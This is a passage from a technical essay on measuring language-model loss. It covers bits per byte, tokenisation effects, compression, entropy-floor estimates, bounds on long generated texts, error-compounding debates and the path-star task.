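Weight decay moves every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding a penalty on large weights, like the one in Bengio's 2003 network. In Bayesian terms, the result is the most probable parameter setting given the data and a prior belief that parameters are small, rather than a maximum-likelihood estimate. In the corpus of "A B", "A B" and "A C", a penalty on the scores for B and C would pull B's probability from 2/3 towards 1/2. Too little decay leaves a wide gap between training and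 held-out loss, and too much makes both losses high. Developers choose the strength by held-out loss, as Kim and colleagues did, and should leave the penalty out of the loss they report.

### Measuring on new text

The safest held-out text is text written after the training data were collected. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared the base models of 19 reasoning models on nine datasets, all newer than every model's training cutoff and grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material. The models' losses correlated strongly across the three groups but not always as strongly across individual datasets, which is a reason to use several.

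Recent test text can still be contaminated, because new pages quote and republish old ones. A developer with access to the training corpus can search it for long exact matches. A match of 20 or more tokens is usually a copy or a stock phrase. Without the corpus, long stretches of near-zero loss suggest contamination, though boilerplate produces them too. A private test set also helps prevent contamination. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI measured its published loss figures on a fixed set from its own codebase, but outsiders cannot repeat that measurement.

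The amount of context must also be the same for every model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) illustrate its effect on ordinary compression programs in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The program gzip reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 32.3% of their size when it processed the whole file, but only to 48.1% when it received separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. For LZMA2, the figures were 23.0% and 50.0%, so it did better than gzip on the whole file but worse on the chunks. Language models also predict less well at the start of a window, where they have little context. One remedy is to use overlapping windows and count only tokens that have at least, say, 1,000 tokens before them, though this takes more computation. Windows with the same number of tokens can also cover different amounts of text. A window of 2,048 tokens covers 8,192 bytes at 4.0 bytes per token and 9,421 bytes at 4.6.

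Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held that loss on one fixed dataset could not compare models with different training data, so they trained models on corpora from different years and compared them on ten benchmarks instead. A model could have a lower loss simply because its training corpus resembles the test text. This is a fair objection to using loss as a general ranking, but a lower loss still means the model predicts that particular text better, and testing on several kinds of text shows whether the advantage is narrow.

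### Bits per byte

A token is not a fixed amount of text, so losses per token are comparable only between models that share a tokeniser. The conversion is

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token),

where the number of bytes per token comes from the test text itself. Suppose two models process the same million bytes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
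| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 217,391 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Total loss (nats) | 500,000 | 478,261 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.690 |

Model 2 is the better predictor because it assigns the whole text a higher probability. Its loss per token is higher because its tokens are longer, and each one is harder to predict.

Bits per byte still depend on the text and its encoding. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) reports that the multilingual model BLOOM needed 1.21 bits per character on Chinese and 0.85 on English news. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, while most English characters take one, so in bits per byte the Chinese figure falls to about 0.40 and the order reverses. Neither unit shows which language the model handles better.

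The conversion also cannot remove the tokeniser's effect on learning. When Delétang and colleagues trained small transformers on Wikipedia, the best tokeniser depended on the size of the network. At 200,000 parameters, networks with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens compressed text to 19.3% of its original size, compared with 22.9% for those using single characters. At 38 million parameters, single characters gave better compression, at 6.4% compared with 9.0%.

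### One string, many tokenisations

Even after conversion, the measured loss is only an upper bound on the loss on the text, because it leaves out some of the probability the model gives the text. With a vocabulary of a, b, c, ab, ca and cab, the string "cab" has four tokenisations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. The tokeniser always picks the same one, called the canonical tokenisation, and the measured loss uses only its probability. The model's probability for the string is the sum over all four. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.0100, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001, with the canonical tokenisation first. They sum to 0.0106, so the true loss on the string is 4.55 nats, while the measured loss is 4.61.

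The number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore estimate it by sampling. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, sampled 128 tokenisations per document for a model trained on news. The estimated perplexity per word fell by less than 0.3% on similar news, from 22.62 to 22.56, and by 1.9% on scientific abstracts, from 179.2 to 175.9. Chirkova and colleagues, using GPT-2 and BLOOM, found gaps in the loss that were mostly below 0.5% but reached 2% on transcribed speeches. Cao and Rimell's largest gap is about 0.4% when also measured in the loss.

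The bound is tight because these models give little probability to unfamiliar tokenisations. In Cao and Rimell's news test, a word that had already appeared in the document had an average loss of 2.59 nats if its tokenisation was the same as before, and 16.69 if it was different. Any probability the models do give to sequences the tokeniser would never produce is wasted, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) finds that removing it can improve the likelihood of the correct sequences. The two models in the table differ by 4.3%, which is more than any of these gaps. A difference of 0.5% between models with different tokenisers would be much less reliable, particularly on text full of long or rare words.

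### From loss to file size

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. The equivalence is exact, up to a couple of bits per file, thanks to a method from the 1970s called arithmetic coding. It turns a model's probabilities into a compressed file as follows, using the invented probabilities for "I really like chocolate" (0.10, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.01):

1. Start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and give each possible first token a segment as wide as its probability. "I" gets a segment of width 0.10.
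2. Divide that segment among the possible second tokens in the same way. The part for "really" has width 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002.
3. Continue to the end. After "like" the width is 0.0005, and after "chocolate" it is 0.000005.
4. Store a binary fraction that falls only within the final segment.

A segment of width 0.000005 needs about −log₂ 0.000005 = 17.6 bits, and with rounding, the code takes at most 19 bits. The plain text takes 23 bytes, or 184 bits. To decompress, a program with the same model rebuilds the segments, finds the one containing the stored number, outputs its token and repeats. The program needs a signal for where to stop, and its probabilities must match the encoder's exactly.

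The total loss in bits is therefore the size of the file, and *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out that one can find it without running the coder. For the million bytes above, the file would be about 90,200 bytes with Model 1 and about 86,200 bytes with Model 2.

Delétang and colleagues applied this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Working in chunks of 2,048 bytes, it compressed the billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size, or 0.66 bits per byte. Although its training data were mainly text, it also compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The abstract reports 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, while the results table reports 48.0% and 21.0%. PNG's best result on the images was 58.5%, and FLAC's on the speech was 30.3%. The Wikipedia snapshot dates from 2006 and Chinchilla's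 training data included Wikipedia, so the text result would fail a test that requires data from after the training cutoff.

Greene's test of Qwen3-14B on 2026 news does not have this weakness. The model has a fifth of Chinchilla's parameters and needed 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip and 2.47 for the more modern zstd. Even Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, needed only 0.80.

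These figures leave out the model itself, which the recipient also needs. With its parameters included at two bytes each, Chinchilla's compressed version of Wikipedia is 140 times larger than the original. Greene calculates that Qwen3-0.6B, at one byte per parameter, would compress such news better than zstd only if there were more than about 2.9 gigabytes of it. The sender can avoid sending the weights if both sides start from the same random network and train it in step, with the sender encoding each batch using the current model before both train on it. The compressed size of the training data is then the sum of the losses along the training curve, plus the size of the training program. A network that learns quickly therefore gives a shorter code than one that reaches the same final loss slowly.

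### Estimating the entropy floor

Apart from sampling error, every measured loss is an upper bound on the entropy floor, but the measurement does not show how large the gap between them is. Computing the floor would require the true distribution, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a language model usually has to be used in its place.

Researchers usually get around this by training a series of models and extrapolating. They assume the loss follows a curve such as L = E + A/Cᵃ, where C is the training compute, and take the constant E as the floor. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.36. The improvements are 0.40 and 0.24, a ratio of 0.6. If each further tenfold increase brings 0.6 times the previous improvement, the remaining improvements add up to 0.24 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 0.36, so E is 2.36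 − 0.36 = 2.00 and the largest model has an excess loss of 0.36.

An error of 0.02 in the third loss moves the estimated floor by six or seven times as much. If that loss were 2.38, the same calculation would give a floor of 2.11, and if it were 2.34, the floor would be 1.86. Measuring more models helps, but the estimate still depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape far beyond the data.

The constant E also depends on the training method, as well as on the language. If no model in the series can represent some regularity, the resulting divergence never disappears and is included in E. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) trains the same grid of models at three strengths of weight decay to compare the fitted coefficients. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the loss levelled off near 3.41 as the number of paraphrases per page increased, which might have been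 mistaken for a floor. Joining the generated text into long documents then lowered the loss by about another 0.07 on the same held-out pages. Longer context can also lower the floor itself, because extra information never increases the average uncertainty about the next token.

Comparing two models on the same text does not require knowing the floor, which is the same for both and cancels. Model 2's advantage of 0.031 bits per byte is therefore also its advantage in excess loss, apart from the small tokenisation gap. The proportion of the excess that a new model removes, however, depends on the floor. Lowering the loss from 2.36 to 2.18 removes 50% of the excess if the floor is 2.00, 72% if it is 2.11 and 36% if it is 1.86.

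## What a per-token loss guarantees about whole generated texts

Developers usually want to predict how a model will perform on whole texts, such as how often it will write a program that runs, from its excess loss per token. By the chain rule, the expected excess losses at each token add up to the KL divergence between the data's and the model's distributions over whole texts, or sequence-level KL. An average excess of 0.001 nats per token therefore gives a sequence-level KL of 1 nat for texts of 1,000 tokens.

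### From excess loss to the probability of an event

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here an event is any property that a text either has or lacks, such as containing a syntax error. Two inequalities, both stated in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), limit this distance (TV) when the KL divergence is known:

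Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Some works, such as *On f-Divergences* (2018), define the distance as twice this quantity, so their constants differ. At 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.71 and the other inequality gives 0.80. Above about 1.6 nats, the other bound is smaller. From 2 nats, Pinsker's bound is 1 or more, so it adds no information, because the distance cannot exceed 1. The table shows the smaller of the two bounds.

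| Excess loss per token (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.99998 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99998 | above 0.99999 |

Suppose 95% of the programs in the corpus compile. If the sequence-level KL is 1 nat, at least 24% of the model's programs compile, but if it is 10 nats, the share that compile could be almost anything. The same limits apply to any score between 0 and 1, because the total variation distance is the largest gap in average score, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

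A better bound applies when every text in the data has a given property. Grouping texts by whether they have the property cannot increase the KL divergence, and the divergence between the grouped distributions is −ln of the probability that the model generates a text with the property. That probability is therefore at least e^(−KL), or about 0.37 when the KL divergence is 1 nat.

In practice, excess losses are far too large for these guarantees to be useful for long texts. No model's loss can be below the entropy floor, so the worse of two models has an excess at least as large as the gap between their losses. In Greene's news test, Qwen3-0.6B's loss was 0.20 bits per byte higher than Qwen3-14B's. The excess for Qwen3-0.6B is therefore at least 0.14 nats per byte, or roughly 550 nats for a 4,000-byte article.

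However, the KL divergence can be large even when the samples are good. Suppose a model matches the data on 99% of documents and gives each of the rest a probability e^1000 times too small. The KL divergence is about 10 nats, but no event's probability is off by more than 0.01. A few extreme probability ratios make the divergence large, so Chen and colleagues prefer to measure coverage, which is how often such ratios occur.

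### Exposure bias and the quadratic bound

With teacher forcing, the loss covers only prefixes that people wrote, but during generation one odd token can lead to contexts that the training text never covered. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes it from error propagation, the build-up of errors along the text that exposure bias may cause.

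The bounds above already allow for exposure bias, even though the loss is computed only on human-written prefixes. A generated text that goes wrong makes its first error after a correct prefix, and the loss accounts for the probability of that error. The loss doesn't measure what the model does afterwards, so the bounds have to cover the worst case.

Samy Bengio and colleagues tried an early remedy called scheduled sampling in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each position in the training context, it randomly chooses between the true token and one generated by the model, and it chooses the model's tokens more often as training proceeds. Making the choice once per sequence instead gave much worse results.

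The method won an image-captioning challenge that year, but Ferenc Huszár objected to it in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015). According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), he suspected that the strategy was inconsistent. In a small example of how that can happen, half of the documents are "A B", half are "C D", and the program replaces the first token with the model's own draw half of the time. The target for the second position still comes from the original document. The target after A is therefore always B when the A is original, but B or D with equal probability when the model drew it, so the best fit gives B a probability of 3/4 after A instead of 1. A quarter of the model's texts are then "A D" or "C B", which no document contains.

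*Flipped Classroom* (2022) cites a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which concluded that exposure bias is a less serious problem in language generation than is widely believed.

The theory of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded examples, bounds how fast errors can accumulate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates a result that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would reach, and gets every step wrong after its first error. The expected number of wrong steps out of n is then at most about εn²/2. For ε = 0.001, that is up to about 5 wrong steps in 100, or 500 in 1,000. Ross and Bagnell used an example with only three states to show that this quadratic growth can occur. The bound is quadratic because it counts every wrong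 step after the first error. If each text instead gets a single pass or fail, the same reasoning gives a failure rate of at most εn.

### The argument that long outputs must fail

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this worry to argue against autoregressive models in general, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, which training can reduce but not eliminate, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001, that is 0.90 at 100 tokens, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000.

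The 0.37 equals the e^(−KL) above because the two formulas agree for a model that matches the data except for giving wrong tokens some probability. If that probability totals e at every position and the data contain only correct answers, the excess loss is −ln(1 − e) per token, so e^(−KL) is exactly (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun's formula therefore gives the worst case for a given excess loss. Real models do better to the extent that their excess loss comes from misjudging the odds between acceptable tokens, which raises the loss but causes no errors.

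Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and lists three premises: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, that independence is a strong assumption.

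Whether errors are independent matters because errors that cluster in some texts leave others without any. If a tenth of prompts have an error rate of 0.01 per token and the rest have none, the average is still 0.001, but 90% of 1,000-token outputs are correct, compared with 37% when every token independently has an error rate of 0.001.

Recovery matters even more, at least when only the end result counts. Miranda suggests a chain with two states, on track and off track. If a model leaves the track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.05, it is on track about 98% of the time, however long the text. A checker that rejects invalid steps, such as the one in the proof language Lean, can bring the model back on track. Miranda gives no measurements, though, and getting the later digits of a long number right doesn't fix a wrong digit in the middle.

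Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant across tokens. They argue that correctness depends on a small number of key tokens, citing a study in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If an answer has 20 key tokens with an error rate of 0.01 each, and the others are never wrong, it is correct 82% of the time at any length. The accuracy of longer texts therefore depends on how quickly the number of key tokens grows. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly than the text, but they acknowledge that their model combines other people's findings and that nobody has fitted it to any benchmark. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines the results most often cited for steep decay and reaches a related conclusion, that accuracy fell mainly with features of the task, such as the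 number of facts to combine, rather than with token count.

Some tasks do fit LeCun's premises. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats an output as correct only if no step produces a token that ruins the answer by itself. If every step has at least a probability ε of producing such a token, the probability of a correct output falls at least exponentially with length. Copying a long string of digits is like this, whereas an essay has many acceptable continuations at most points.

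### Error rates measured over long outputs

Repetitive tasks with one right answer test the formula well because every step is a key step. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models, without tools, on shifting letters along the alphabet, adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The formula did not fit any of the 19 curves of accuracy against length. Accuracy stayed near 100% and then collapsed faster than exponentially, at lengths between 7 and 344 steps. Varying difficulty cannot explain this, because mixing easy and hard prompts makes the decay slower than exponential. The error rate per step must have been higher in longer tasks.

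Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also rejected a constant rate, using eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. They assume that small errors in the attention mechanism add up over the context, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

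accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × length²)).

With r = 0.0001, it compares as follows with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |

Accuracy is higher than LeCun's formula predicts on short tasks and lower on moderately long ones. The alternative formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely in one case. For very long tasks, it predicts that accuracy falls as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay. This conflicts with Hou and colleagues' account, though they found that several curve shapes fit their own data about equally well, and they consider the mechanism an open question.

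One possible mechanism is that models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running sum, adding one word's number per turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

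To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, as one would expect of a system trained to continue text in the way it began. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a formula that is not fitted to data. If each earlier error adds to the chance of another, the error rate in the formula grows by a constant factor per step. At 1% growth per step, a rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0027 by step 100.

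Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the context, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may weaken its influence. The other two studies also included reasoning models, but their errors arose within a single reply, so the results don't conflict.

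Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum each model could complete in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make an error in about 1 in 10,000 steps. Under the same assumption, LeCun's formula is also encouraging, because raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

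*LongProc* (2025) tested longer procedures and again found that the error rate per entry mostly rose with output length, although a constant rate fit Gemini 1.5 Pro well on two tasks. All of these models are older than today's best models, and a model allowed to write code can use a program for such repetitive work. I therefore put more weight on the shape of the curves than on the lengths at which they drop.

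### When the length of the text does not matter

Measured errors do build up, but a theorem by Foster and colleagues shows that maximum likelihood need not cause this. It rests on three assumptions:

- The N training documents are independent draws from the data distribution.
- The family of K candidate models includes one that matches the data distribution exactly.
- Training finds the candidate with the highest likelihood.

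Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ)/N,

where D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole texts, defined by D² = Σ(√p − √q)². No event's probability shifts by more than D, and the length of the texts does not appear in the formula. If ln(K/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million documents, D is at most 0.045, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

For the result not to depend on length, the score for a whole text must also have a fixed maximum, and K must not grow with length. Transformers plausibly meet the second condition because they use the same parameters at every position. With separate parameters for each position, ln K would grow in proportion to length.

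The theorem is consistent with (1 − e)ⁿ, but shows that the per-token error rate e need not stay fixed as n grows. A longer document contains more predictions made with the same parameters, so it provides more evidence against wrong candidates. When each prompt has a single correct continuation, the guaranteed bound on e falls in proportion to 1/n, which cancels the effect of length. Ross and Bagnell's analysis does not include this improvement because it starts from the share of wrong choices per step, and a bound on that share does not improve with longer examples.

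Under the same assumptions, the KL divergence can still grow with length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of simple models for which the divergence is at least n/(4N) with probability at least 1/4. They also observed linear growth in transformers trained on a graph-reasoning task. The excess loss can therefore make long texts seem much worse than they are.

For real networks, the guarantee is only qualitative. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has ln K of about 11 billion, so the limit on D stays above 1 until the corpus has more than 22 billion documents. Experiments by Foster and colleagues gave mixed results. Length made little difference when networks copied an expert at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. But when transformers learned to close sequences of brackets, errors increased with length even though the learner had the same architecture as the expert. They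 attribute this increase to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

### When no candidate matches the data

The second assumption is false for human language, and without it length matters again. Suppose the documents have 1,000 tokens and the family has only two models:

- Model 1 matches the data on 99% of documents. On the remaining 1%, which it recognises from the first token, it puts half of its probability on gibberish at every later position.
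- Model 2 puts 0.5% of its probability on gibberish at every position of every document.

For a 1,000-token document, Model 1's excess loss is about 0.01 × 1,000 × ln 2 = 6.9 nats, and Model 2's is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5.0 nats. Maximum likelihood therefore favors Model 2, even though only 0.7% of its texts are free of gibberish, compared with 99% of Model 1's. At 100 tokens, Model 2 would still have the lower loss, but 61% of its texts would be free of gibberish. A developer could detect the problem by comparing the models' losses on each document, because Model 2 has the higher loss on 99% of documents.

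Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is a general risk. They still assume independent documents and exact maximisation, but they no longer require a candidate to match the data. They also assume that no candidate gives any token less than 1/W of its probability under the data distribution. The chosen model's D² is then at most (n ln W)/δ times the best candidate's, up to a constant factor and terms that vanish as the corpus grows. The factor n cannot be removed in general, because in some families the chosen model is that much worse. Without the limit W, the ratio can be infinite.

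They then ask whether a better training method could avoid the penalty. One existing estimator keeps the ratio constant at any length, but it compares whole-text probabilities for every pair of candidates, which is impractical for large families. They prove that for methods that fit each position in turn, with separate parameters, the ratio must grow in proportion to n in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not directly cover transformers, which share parameters across positions. The best candidate's D² in the theorem's example is only 2⁻ⁿ, so even n times that is negligible.

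Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows more slowly than every power of n, even for simplified linear models. These results describe worst cases, and Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether their measure of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining on real text.

### Temperature, truncation and the most probable text

These guarantees all apply to text sampled from the model's own distribution, which many products adjust. Lowering the temperature to T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the three-document corpus, where B follows A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, a temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The model fit the corpus exactly, but the KL divergence between the corpus distribution and the output distribution is now 0.049 nats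 at each such choice, or 4.9 nats over 100 of them.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines nucleus sampling as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, setting the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescaling the rest. With a threshold of 0.6, only B would remain after A. The KL divergence from the data is then infinite, and a bound based on the loss gives no information.

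Truncation can nevertheless improve the text, because next-token training leaves some probability on gibberish. If that share is 0.001 per token, 63% of texts with 1,000 tokens will contain gibberish. Removing exactly those tokens from the distribution would prevent this. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. However, this also discards some rare but legitimate tokens.

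The most probable text can be quite unlike a typical one, so outputting it may not be the safest choice. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, and together they have a probability of 8%. Nearly all real sequences have between 50 and 70 heads. The loss on 100 heads is 0.51 nats per flip, well below the entropy of 0.67, so an unusually low loss can be a sign that a text is atypical.

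Language models have shown the same effect. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) reported that beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once, produced writing that was bland, incoherent or repetitive. Sampling from the full distribution had the opposite fault, because it included many improbable tokens that were unreliable. The paper introduced nucleus sampling and found it the best method then available for generating long passages. Those models are now obsolete, but the coin example does not depend on the quality of the model, so even a perfect model's most probable text could be one that hardly anyone would write.

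A developer can get a firmer guarantee about a particular decoding method by checking sampled outputs than from the loss. If 300 independent outputs contain no failure of some kind, the rate of that failure on prompts like those tested is below 1% with 95% confidence. The same calculation applies at any temperature, truncation setting or text length.

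## Tasks that a low average loss can leave unlearned

A model can fail a task even when its average loss is low, and checking samples can reveal the failure. Suppose a 1,000-token court report ends with a one-token verdict. Raising the verdict's probability from 50% to 99% lowers the loss on that token by ln(0.99/0.50) = 0.683 nats, but lowers the average over the report by only 0.0007 nats. The average would fall just as much if the probability of every token rose by 0.07% of its value, for example from 0.3000 to 0.3002. So if a new model's average loss is 0.05 nats per token lower, the developer can't tell from that alone whether it predicts verdicts any better.

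### Scoring only the tokens that need long context

Developers have often cited low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model can use a context of 32,000 tokens or more. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, compared models' perplexity on long government reports with their scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, and found almost no correlation.

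They used LongEval to trace the problem. In this test, the model has to find a number somewhere in a long prompt. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the long context. Perplexity on the number's tokens correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly correlated with it.

Ordinary text has no labels for such tokens, so Fang and colleagues find them with a strong reference model. For each token they compute

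ln q(token | full context) − ln q(token | short context),

where the short context is, for example, the last 64 tokens. A key token is one for which this difference is large and to which the reference model also gives a fairly high probability with the full context. The second condition excludes tokens that stay hard to predict however much text comes before them. On LongEval, the difference alone told answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and the two conditions together reached 98.2%. In the government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2 nats, which means that the full context made them at least 7.4 times more probable. Perplexity on key tokens alone, which Fang and colleagues call LongPPL, had a correlation of −0.96 with LongBench scores.

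*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. This is compatible with the previous result because the paper counts any improvement, however small.

LongPPL also has limits. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their scores are sometimes extremely large. In a comparison of short reasoning strategies, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found weaker rank correlations for LongPPL (0.60 and 0.62) than for ordinary perplexity (0.82).

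Training can use the same idea by weighting tokens unequally in the loss. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suspect that giving every token equal weight contributes to weak long-context ability. When Fang and colleagues gave key tokens more weight in fine-tuning, accuracy on LongEval rose by up to 22%. But the result is no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate, because the weight depends on which token occurred. If two continuations are equally common and one has five times the weight of the other, the best fit gives the heavier one a probability of 5/6 instead of 1/2.

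### The path-star task

Extra weight helps only if the model can learn the decisive token from the gradient it gets. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task in which ordinary training doesn't teach the model that token. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a start node and several separate arms leading away from it. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start node and the node at the end of one arm. The model must write out the path between them.

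For example, let the arms be 5→2→9→7 and 5→8→1→4, and let the goal be 4. The correct answer is "5 8 1 4". Working backwards makes this easy, since only one edge leads to 4 and only one leads to 1. Training goes wrong as follows:

1. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its context. After "5 8", it can find the next node by looking up the only edge that starts at 8. The same lookup gives 4 after 1.
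2. The model soon learns this lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The loss on these nodes falls almost to zero, and so does their gradient.
3. Only the choice between 8 and 2 still contributes to the loss. To get it right, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal.
4. A trace with one wrong step ends at an arbitrary node, so a partly correct procedure predicts the first node no better than a useless one. The gradient therefore gives no direction towards the complete procedure.

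With 10 candidate operations for each of four steps, training would have to search 10,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They note that these assumptions can fail for path-star graphs because every step repeats the same operation.

This failure would barely raise the average loss. With two arms, a model that follows edges perfectly but guesses the arm gets half of its answers wrong. If the path has 20 nodes, its average loss is only 0.693/20 = 0.035 nats per answer token, a perplexity of 1.04.

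Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, the only one of the three that OpenAI had already pretrained.

| Arms | Nodes in path | Guessing | Ordinary training | First choice only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
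| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the model did no better than guessing. The mistake comes at the first choice, so this is a different problem from errors that compound during generation. To confirm that the models used the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a random arm. On graphs with up to 10 arms, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

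Training on the first choice alone, without the rest of the path, did not help either, so the lookup does not seem to interfere with learning the first choice directly. The lookup does harm because it is all the model learns from the later nodes, when it could have learned from them to trace an arm.

Teacherless training replaces the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. It worked for GPT-2 Large on most of the smaller graphs, and the model learned the later nodes first, as one would expect if it works backwards from the goal. But only one of the two models without pretraining succeeded, and only on the smallest graph. When the path was reversed, GPT-2 Large was nearly perfect even with ordinary training.

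### Learning the task with small changes

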